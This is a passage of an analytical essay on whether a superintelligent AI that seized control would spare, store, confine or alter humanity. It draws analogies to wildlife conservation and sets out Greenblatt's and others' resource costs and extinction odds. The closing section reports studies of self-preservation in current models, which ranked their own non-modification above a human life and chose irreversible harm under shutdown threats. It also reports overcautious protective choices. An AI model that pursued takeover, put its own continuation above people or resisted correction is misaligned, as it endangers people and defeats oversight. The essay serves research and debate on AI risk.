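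An AI could use even fewer resources by keeping an imitation of humanity. *AI 2027* also describes engineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" and that sit in office-like rooms all day approving of whatever the AI does. In the discussion of his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but he does not count an improved copy as humanity surviving. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay compares this to satisfying a wish for a pet with a plush toy. If the AI counted an imitation as humanity, the option that satisfied it with the fewest resources might include no humans, even as data.

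### What a delay costs

Keeping people alive takes very little energy. Yudkowsky (2024) points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone now alive. That is about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output of roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Growing food and running shelters would take more, but even a thousand times as much would be about 2 parts in 10¹².

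In Greenblatt's view, the main cost is delay. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number within reach at about 4 billion, and a comment below it says that every few years of delay loses one. If the AI waits *d* years, and each *g* years of waiting loses one of *N* galaxies, the share it gives up is

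share = *d* / (*g* × *N*).

Taking "every few years" to mean three gives the following prices. The delays are Greenblatt's guesses from the comments on his essay.

| What the AI waits for | Delay | Share given up | In galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving everyone into shelters | 1 month | 7 parts in 10¹² | 0.03 |
| Leaving Earth alone | 1 year | 8 parts in 10¹¹ | 0.33 |
| Leaving Earth alone, at his upper limit | 3 years | 2.5 parts in 10¹⁰ | 1 |

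All three are under a billionth, as Soares says, and he thinks the delays would probably be shorter. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier given a similar range in the discussion of Soares's essay. He estimated that killing humans would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and thought that keeping Earth livable would slow it by about a month rather than a year. Neither guess comes from an engineering study, and the two are probably not independent, since both men take part in the same debate.

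The calculation also casts doubt on the idea that scanning people would take few resources. An AI would have to round people up to scan them alive, much as it would to shelter them, and Greenblatt says in a comment that the two delays seem comparable. Scanning might then save little compared with sheltering, and an AI trying to save resources would have less reason to prefer it. The AI in *AI 2027* avoids this delay by scanning people it has already killed, so it also doesn't have to take over without mass killing.

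These figures assume a patient AI with no serious rivals. If the AI instead valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 8 parts in 10,000 of that value, more than a hundred million times the figure in the table. Greenblatt adds that such an impatient AI would have less reason to take over in the first place and would be more willing to make deals with people. Competition could also increase the loss. Christiano points out that a delay of a few days hardly matters to AIs as a group, but one AI could lose much of its share if the others kept going. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

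People left free might also build a second superintelligent AI that could threaten the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this. A commenter replies that several AI guards for each person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. The guards would be like a reserve's fence, but they would protect the AI from the people it keeps. If the commenter is right, including guards would not much change how the options rank by the resources they need.

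### Two budgets

Suppose an AI is willing to spend at most 1 part in 10¹¹ of its resources on humanity. By Greenblatt's estimate, scans would use a tenth of that. Shelters that delayed the AI by a month would just fit. Leaving Earth alone would take eight times the budget if it delayed the AI by a year, and would fit only if the delay were less than about six weeks. A budget of 1 part in 10⁸ would cover everything in the first table. Even if leaving Earth alone took a full billionth of the AI's resources, it would use only a tenth of that larger budget.

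Governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes comes to around 0.07% of world output. An AI that set aside the same share of its resources for humans would have 700,000 times the billionth needed to spare Earth. Greenblatt calls an AI's motivation to keep humans alive "large" if it exceeds 1 part in 1,000 (0.1%), so governments' modest concern for wildlife would nearly qualify.

But an AI with enough resources to leave Earth alone would not necessarily do so. If brain scans fully satisfied it, it would keep the scans and use the remaining resources for something else. It would leave Earth alone only if it saw enough added value in living people on their own planet to justify the extra resources. By Greenblatt's figures, the extra is 999 parts in 10¹² of the AI's resources. Saving that much gives the AI little reason to choose storage unless it sees almost no added value in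 the living planet.

Leaving Earth alone would take more resources than sheltering only humans, but it could be the most efficient option for an AI that valued many species. It would protect them all at once, while shelters would need a separate design for each. A reserve with 150 threatened plants can cost less than banking each of them for the same reason. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay notes that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans, which would make plans for keeping everyone alive look much more resource-intensive. Greenblatt thinks it would naturally care more about humans.

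### A share of wealth or a price for each galaxy

Greenblatt's argument depends on taking "caring slightly" to mean being willing to give up a very small share of one's resources. The first commenter to object takes it to mean valuing something much less than the alternatives. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy a peach every time, rather than spend 1% of their fruit money on apples, unless they tire of peaches or like variety. The commenter argues that an AI that values an inhabited Earth much less than a galaxy will likewise never give up a galaxy for Earth, even if the AI has billions of other galaxies.

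Suppose that sparing Earth costs a share *q* of the AI's *N* galaxies. An AI that will give up a share *s* for humans spares Earth when

*s* > *q*,

while an AI to which humans are worth a fixed amount, *h* galaxies, spares it when

*h* > *q* × *N*.

For a year's delay, *q* is 8 parts in 10¹¹ and *q* × *N* is a third of a galaxy. If a galaxy has a hundred billion stars, the second AI would accept the delay to save humanity only if it valued humanity more than about 33 billion stars. It could value people as much as a billion stars and still let them die. A wealthier AI would have to value humanity even more, because the same share of a larger *N* is more galaxies.

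Greenblatt replies that he is not assuming any taste for variety. He would call the attitude to apples a slight preference rather than slight caring, and agrees that the size of the universe could swamp such a preference. By caring he means a disposition to give up a tiny share of one's resources even after learning that they are vast and that this share could achieve a great deal elsewhere. He argues that people have this disposition, and that even fairly strict utilitarians, who want to produce as much good as possible, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out aliens for their resources when leaving them alone meant giving up so little. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans.

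The objector still thinks that caring by shares suits people, whose motives work rather like factions in a parliament, but is a bad fit for an AI produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour. Another commenter finds it implausible that an advanced mind would be this insensitive to scale, since a general form of that insensitivity would ruin many other abilities. Greenblatt answers that an AI's values need not all rise in proportion to the number of galaxies, and that nobody should be confident that they will. Nobody in the exchange has direct evidence about such an AI, and the human examples show only that an intelligent mind can care by shares.

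An AI's insensitivity to scale would have mixed effects on people. The shoppers in Atlanta offered to pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. An AI with a similar attitude to galaxies would hardly notice the loss of one in 4 billion, which would make it more willing to spare Earth. If it had the same attitude to humans, it would see little reason to keep eight billion of them rather than a few thousand.

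### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky's essay answers a simpler hope, popular among people who want faster AI development, that the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for Earth. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that sunlight could still reach Earth, it would lose a fraction of its power equal to Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

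π*R*² / (4π*D*²) = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where *R* is Earth's radius and *D* its distance from the Sun, both in metres. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is about $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay object that Arnault does give money away. One puts his donations at around $100 million, which would cover more than a million gifts of $77. But those donations go to causes Arnault chose, and Yudkowsky had already limited his comparison to goals in which the rich agent has no interest. He says the outcome depends almost entirely on the condition "if he wanted to". The essay is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system, but it leaves open what an AI with a weak preference would do. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that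 did want people alive would not need a large solar system, since the 800 gigawatts they would need is a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

He also argues that trade would not rescue people. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this assumes that both will go on existing, whatever happens. When cars replaced horses, many owners sent their horses to glue factories because a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its hay. Soares also mentions horses, and notes that some are still around because people like having them.

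Even an AI that liked having people around might have many other causes to support. One commenter imagines a far more advanced AI explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, every earlier generation of AI would want one too. If an Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources and the AI gives away only 1 part in 10⁸ in total, ten such requests use up everything it would give. Others reply that humans already have the planet, so they would not be asking for a gift. They add that the AI has to decide what to do with the people on it, whereas most other good causes would start from nothing. This reply makes humanity likelier to benefit than a random stranger writing to Arnault for money, but it doesn't show how high a priority humanity would be for the AI.

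### Nesov's argument from cost

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* draws a more hopeful lesson from extinct species. Nesov argues that since people began to care about conservation, the species in danger have been those that are hard to save. People may need to be made aware of the harm they do, to act together, or to put up with the damage a species causes. A mature superintelligence would have little trouble with any of these. If it had even a slight wish for humans to continue, he expects it would keep them and give them as good a life as their small share of resources allowed. They would lose nearly everything else in the universe, and any chance of becoming the equals of the AIs in charge.

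The conservation record partly supports the idea that people save what is cheap to save. Governments have mostly protected land that few people wanted. But people also neglect species that would be cheap to save, such as the many plants that survive only in human care and are still missing from seed banks. Even when saving a species costs little, somebody must notice it and make the effort.

Greenblatt allows for this kind of neglect. He writes that people and organisations almost never pursue very small goals well when those goals need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, because each one takes some attention to organise. An AI might likewise have a slight wish to keep humans alive but never act on it. He thinks this unlikely, since an AI planning a huge industrial expansion might be better able to handle small matters. The humans would also be living on the site of its first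 factories, which makes them harder to overlook than a rare plant.

In the discussion below Nesov's essay, a sceptic cites indigenous peoples and extinct species as cases where people did not care enough to protect them, and asks why AIs trained on human data would behave any better. A commenter who appears to be Nesov replies that billionaires and governments face more problems than they can afford to solve, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case that an AI would easily have the resources to help. The commenter concedes that this argument works only if the AI has some concern for humanity to begin with, and puts the chance of extinction at perhaps 20%.

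### Selling the records

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep records of them that others would want. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible way they know for humanity to live on after such an AI. In their scenario, the AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends probes to harvest the energy of distant stars. Far away, the probes meet aliens with their own superintelligence, who buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. The digital humans, living in an alien zoo, can then debate whether everyone really died. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy outcome, and they mostly expect the AI to kill everyone.

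Greenblatt gives trade a larger role. When asked, he guessed that 60% of his hope rests on trade and 40% on AIs being slightly kind. He includes both ordinary trade with aliens the AI eventually meets and acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would want and act on it, expecting the other to do the same. Someone far away who cares about people could then influence the AI without contacting it.

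If the AI is keeping humans to sell, what it should keep depends on the buyers, and one commenter thinks they would favour storage. Some might pay most for humans who had never left their own solar system, but others might prefer an untouched copy from before the takeover, or want humans only as a curiosity. The AI has to decide before it knows who the buyers are, and a stored copy suits the widest range of them. Greenblatt replies that a buyer who cares about humans would probably also care about what they want, and most humans would not want to be killed and copied. Sheltering them takes only slightly more resources than storing them. He would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death.

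A scan kept for sale may never run. Greenblatt agrees with another commenter that a paused copy that nobody ever starts counts as a death. He expects that an AI with any motive to run its scans would do so, because running some of them would take almost none of its resources. An AI able to make a working scan could presumably start it at any time, whereas the northern white rhino's frozen embryos have yet to produce a calf.

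### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt combines these considerations to estimate how many people would die if AIs took over against their developers' intentions. The figures are his own guesses, and he calls the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs would have some small motive to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that something makes this motive insufficient, such as impatience or a race between AIs, at around 20%. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the small motive exists and is enough. He then allows for a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which brings the chance of extinction from industrial expansion down to 15%. To this he adds two other causes of extinction.

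| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

The total is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects an average of 35% of people to die, mostly during the takeover or in the expansion that follows. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50%.

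Greenblatt later became slightly more pessimistic. In a comment, he put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to devote more than 1 part in 10¹⁰ of their resources to keeping humans alive at 35%. He raised the chance that expansion alone would kill more than half of all people, or do something as bad to them, from roughly 25% to 35%. He also gave about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction, apparently from expansion alone, for which the essay had given 15%. He said much of that change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. Another commenter doubted that anyone knows enough to put numbers on such questions. Greenblatt moved one of his main estimates by ten points after some further thought and discussion, which suggests that the estimates are imprecise.

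Greenblatt does not count someone as dead if the AI copies their mind into a computer and they agree to this, or would accept it after thinking it over. His 75% of cases without extinction therefore include some in which nobody has a body. He doubts that a stricter definition would change his numbers much, because he expects an AI that cared about people to respect their wish to stay physically alive. A commenter who disputed this thought most people, with their present beliefs, would regard uploading as closer to death than to survival.

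## Which differences between conservationists and an AI change the prediction

Greenblatt expects an AI that cared about people to respect their wish to stay physically alive. The conservation record gives little support for this, since conservationists decide what to do with animals without their consent, as they did when they caught the last wild condors. But an AI could ask people what they want. It would also differ from conservationists in its resources, in who else had a say in its decisions and in where its values came from.

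### What the care is for

In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that people care a little about weak creatures getting what they want. On his account, people care about the wishes of actual cows, rather than having a taste for cow-shaped objects that a better design might satisfy more fully. They try not to do things that cows would find perverse if they understood them. They kill cows when it helps them get something else, but not for arbitrarily small gains. Christiano thought people would give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the wishes of existing weak creatures. An AI with much less of the same concern would let humans live, because killing them would gain it so little. Storing a brain scan would not satisfy this concern, since most people don't want to be killed and copied.

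Soares accepted that an AI spending a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences, in precisely the right way, might well give them an enjoyable future. But he thought that "satisfying preferences" could mean many things, few of which go well. For example, it is unclear whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He also doubted that people have the trait Christiano described. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it friendship rather than carry out its wishes. So an agent willing to use a few resources to satisfy others' preferences may still not do so if it finds a use for those resources that it likes better.

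On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which an AI could act on a slight preference for "free people getting what they want":

| What the AI does | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish, within a small budget of energy and matter | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Separates people so they can't kill each other, then grants their wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives |
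| Fulfils every apparent preference | These include spite and vengeance |
| Governs people by the values of the 2020s | People outgrow those values but have to keep living by them |
| Counts all animals almost equally as people | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals |
| Digitises everyone and leaves them alone | The first person to master the simulation becomes its permanent dictator |

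They offer these as examples, not predictions. Christiano's answer to Soares would address several of them. He said most people would try something else if they learned that the creatures they were helping hated the help. Some utilitarians might continue with a plan that its intended beneficiaries considered as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual. In his view, an AI could avoid killing humans without working out what they would want after ideal reflection.

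Soares replied that he worried about cases where nobody objects. People might endorse each of a long series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager with enough power could make a foolish philosophy permanent. Another participant answered that anyone afraid of harming aliens in this way could leave them alone. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

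A toy calculation shows how little it might take. Let *k* be the weight an AI gives to people getting what they want, and *s* the weight it gives to its own tastes in what people should be like. Leaving people free scores *k*. Suppose an altered humanity would give people 30% of what they want and suit the AI's tastes perfectly. That scores 0.3*k* + *s*, so the AI makes the change if

*s* > 0.7*k*.

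If the AI's preference is weak, *k* is tiny, but then an equally tiny *s* is enough for it to choose an altered humanity, however rich it is. If the AI counts an unwanted change as a harm worth −2*k*, the altered humanity scores *s* − 2*k*, and the AI's tastes must weigh more than three times as much as its concern for it to choose the change. So people's objections help only to the extent that the AI minds overriding them.

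Conservation is weaker evidence than Christiano's example of cows for the kind of concern he describes, which is concern for what individuals want. A commenter on the exchange noted that people do a lot to protect endangered species but almost nothing for what individual animals want. A studbook coordinator can succeed completely while frustrating every animal in the programme. An AI that cared about humanity in the way the coordinator cares about a species could store or confine people, while one that cared in the way Christiano describes would probably leave them free. This difference can change the prediction more than any other, but we cannot learn from the conservation record which kind of concern an AI would have.

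### Whether it would leave people as they are

An AI might also keep people but alter them, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the screwworm fly. They say on If Anyone Builds It that the human wish to preserve nature is mixed up with all our other values, and that an AI's would be too. Another page there mentions modern chickens whose breasts grow so large that the birds cannot walk, but farmers breed chickens for meat. A fairer test is how people treat animals they want to keep for the animals' own sake.

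Ethicists and conservationists have recently debated when it could be right to wipe out a species on purpose by changing its genes. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) take up the question in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*. According to Texas A&M University (2025), their cases are the screwworm, a malaria mosquito and invasive rodents. In The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species*, some of the team say it would require very strong moral arguments, decisions made together with local communities, and a careful study of the environmental effects. Even this qualified approval worries a writer for the Prindle Institute (2026), who doubts that people are equipped to control nature to such an extent.

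Conservationists are closely divided over milder changes. In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature adopted what IUCN (2025) calls the first global policy on synthetic biology and conservation. Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) puts the vote in favour at 88%. The members also rejected, by a single vote, a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species, according to Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). Revive & Restore and Beyond GM were on opposite sides, and both describe the moratorium vote as narrow. Supporters of the technology mostly want to help species survive, for example by making frogs more resistant to disease (Truthdig, *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*).

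Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that people would consider drastic changes to the worst parasites, but conservationists do not generally want to redesign species to suit their tastes. Some of this restraint comes from fear of mistakes. IUCN's defeated motion, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), objects that releasing engineered organisms is irreversible and has unforeseeable effects. A superintelligent AI might foresee the effects and be able to reverse them. The remaining reason for restraint would be a liking for wild things as they are, which tourists showed when they bid most for pandas in their natural habitat, but which an AI might not share.

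An AI that cared about many species might also see humans much as people see the screwworm, as a species that harms other animals. People slaughter more than 70 billion farmed animals a year (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, *Speciesism in AI*, 2025). The case for eradicating the screwworm depends partly on the lack of a milder remedy, but an AI could change what people eat, so it would have a motive to interfere with people but not to kill them. The possibility of editing people makes altered humans moderately more likely than the conservation record suggests. It doesn't make storing humans more likely, since redesigning people might take more resources than leaving them alone.

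### What Earth is worth to an AI

Habitat is expensive for people, but Greenblatt estimates that an AI might be able to spare Earth using less than a billionth of its resources. Governments mostly protect land that few people want, such as bare mountains. If an AI that had spread into space did the same, Earth could be one of the places it protected, because Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets, and the galaxies within reach contain vastly more.

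The comparison fails if the AI has a use for everything. Governments leave a mountain summit alone partly because nobody can farm it, but an AI that turned all matter into computers could use any planet. Even if sparing people took only a small share of its resources, it would do so only if it had at least a slight wish to. If it did have that wish, the small share required would be a strong reason to expect something better for people than storage.

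Earth would also be most valuable to the AI at the start, when its only factories, mines and power stations would probably be here. Humans would therefore be in the most danger at the start and in less as the AI's industry moved into space, whereas a remote forest is usually safe until a road reaches it. An AI racing a rival might not slow down to spare humans, even if it expected to have no use for Earth ten years later. People killed in the first year would gain nothing from the AI's later wealth unless it had kept a record from which it could revive them. So Earth's low long-term value to the AI strongly favours leaving it alone if the AI is patient and has no rivals, but hardly at all if it is in a race.

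### Who decides, and who can object

The people who care about a species often don't decide how to keep it. Tourists wanted forest for pandas, for example, but agencies paid for captive breeding. A single AI that cared about humans would also control the resources, so it would get what it preferred, whether or not that was good for humans.

The disadvantage of one AI controlling everything is that nobody else could overrule it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that farms came under pressure to treat hens better because some people cared about the hens themselves and had some power. If the AI were content with brain scans, no such campaigners would exist to demand more. If there were several AIs, one might care about people and be able to bargain for them, though the AIs might also race one another. A single decision-maker makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, without clearly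 favouring either.

Unlike frogs, humans can tell their keeper what they want. Indigenous peoples' objections to collecting worked best when the collectors still needed something from them. An AI might need nothing from humans, so they would have to rely on it caring about what they said. But if it did care, it could very easily find out that they did not want to be frozen.

Asking has limits too, as Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a series of fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans may act only in ways that ants could recognise. When a fungus spreads, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, a council has given up asking the ants about things they could never understand, and instead debates what the ants would want if they did understand. In a third,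 the ant hill is sacred. Humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the hill but never alter it, so the ants cannot spread to other planets, even if they might have liked to.

The third memoir is much like leaving Earth alone, and Conitzer allows that some people might find it acceptable. The problem he raises is about options that the weaker party cannot understand. People do understand being killed, scanned or locked up, and can give a clear answer about each. An AI that listened would therefore avoid the outcomes this comparison mainly warns of, although it might still lead people into bad outcomes later, through choices they didn't understand. People's ability to speak makes storage much less likely if the AI cares what they want, but changes almost nothing if it doesn't.

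### One species' habits

Conservation shows how only one species behaves, and its efforts are recent and uneven. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much to infer from that. As Christiano summarised it, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a long list of accidents that an AI would not share, such as our ancestors trading favours, using empathy to predict one another and adopting religions. Christiano replied that a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds would have their own possible causes of it. For example, developers train AIs to please people and to imitate writers who were often kind.

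He took more seriously the objection that training could remove an AI's kindness if kindness seriously handicapped it in its training tasks. Training continues as an AI becomes more capable, whereas evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were still fairly unintelligent and did not keep optimising them as they became clever.

One case can't settle this. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from few observations, puts the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials at

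(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Humans are the only species we can use as a test case, and if we count them as kind, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/3 chance that the next mind will be kind too. But the rule applies only if the next mind is another draw from the same process, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether evolution and training are alike in this way. The small sample should make us much less confident in any prediction based on conservation, whether hopeful or grim.

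### How current models weigh people, animals and nature

Current AI models are at least products of training, so their choices are more direct evidence about such minds. They often protect people and animals more than the situation requires. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 285 short dilemmas. In one, a healthy girl is playing in ankle-deep seawater, and a camera is lying in the same water. A robot can deal with only one first, and the other has to wait 30 seconds. Across the dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol dealt with the person or animal first in 31% of its answers, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 47%. Four human raters never did. When the dilemma involved two objects, the models generally rescued the more fragile one, so they could usually compare the risks.

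Versions of Qwen3.5 trained only to predict text, before any training in how to behave, already showed the same habit. This fits the idea that human writing passes on some concern for living things. But the girl was in almost no danger, and the dilemma leaves out whether she wanted to leave the water. A model that moves her anyway is protecting her without considering what she wants, which is more like an overcautious zookeeper's care than the kindness Christiano describes.

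Models also favour humans over most animals, though perhaps not because they are human. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked seven models to choose between two sinking boats. The models nearly always saved one human rather than up to 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults showed in an earlier study. In a second set of dilemmas, the models read descriptions of the mental abilities of a human and a chimpanzee and chose which one to give medicine.

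| Choice | People in an earlier study | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Human or equally able chimpanzee | Favoured the human | None had a preference |
| Less able human or abler chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Five favoured the chimpanzee, two had no preference |
| Abler human or less able chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Six favoured the human, one had no preference |

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models may value mental ability rather than species, though the test may exaggerate this because it drew attention to ability and gave the models little else to go on. A superintelligent AI that also valued mental ability rather than species could rank other AIs far above people. In another test, four models went along with prompts about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens 59% of the time, but refused 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins.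 The models seem to have learned people's uneven treatment of animals from training, as well as people's concern for them.

Researchers have also tried to measure how much of one thing a model would trade for another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a curve to the answers:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, or of any other good, and *a* and *b* depend on which good it is. By this method GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

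On this curve, each tenfold increase in *N* adds the same amount of value, so going from one person to 5,000 gives ln 5,000 / ln(8 × 10⁹), or 37%, of the gain from going to eight billion. An AI with such values would get over a third of the benefit from a colony of a few thousand people, the size some writers imagine. It would stop there, and lose the other 63%, only if keeping everyone else took too many resources. This calculation extends the curve to much larger numbers than a survey can test well.

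The exchange rates are also unstable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models similar questions, either with no task or while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the AI itself from being modified above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other tasks. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) likewise found that rewording a question about sacrificing one life to save more could greatly change the answers. These surveys can show that models usually rank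 saving lives above receiving money, but not the exact exchange rate at which an AI would give up a person.

Models that say they care about nature often fail to act on that concern under pressure. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave 21 models decisions in which one option would irreversibly harm people, nature or AI systems for a short-term gain. They added pressure in steps, such as a single target to meet or a threat to shut the model down. Scores ran from 0, for a model that never chose the irreversible harm, to 1, for one that always did. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0, and the worst model scored 0.927. Most of the models expressed high concern but still chose the harm under pressure. Northen and Wang ran the test only once per model, and they warn that Claude models helped write the scenarios, which could have favoured other Claude models.

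Their companion paper, *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), describes an attempt to give models more durable concern by teaching them how people and ecosystems depend on each other. It warns that teaching a model to value nature could lead it to put "nature over people", so the researchers removed by hand any training text that presented the absence of humans as a good outcome.

The pressure test is better evidence of what a model will do for an employer than of what an AI would do after taking over. A model that destroys a wetland to meet a quota may be following orders, not showing that it doesn't care about the wetland, and an AI in control of the world would have no employer setting quotas. But if its own goals put as much pressure on it as a quota does, it could override its concern for people in the same way.
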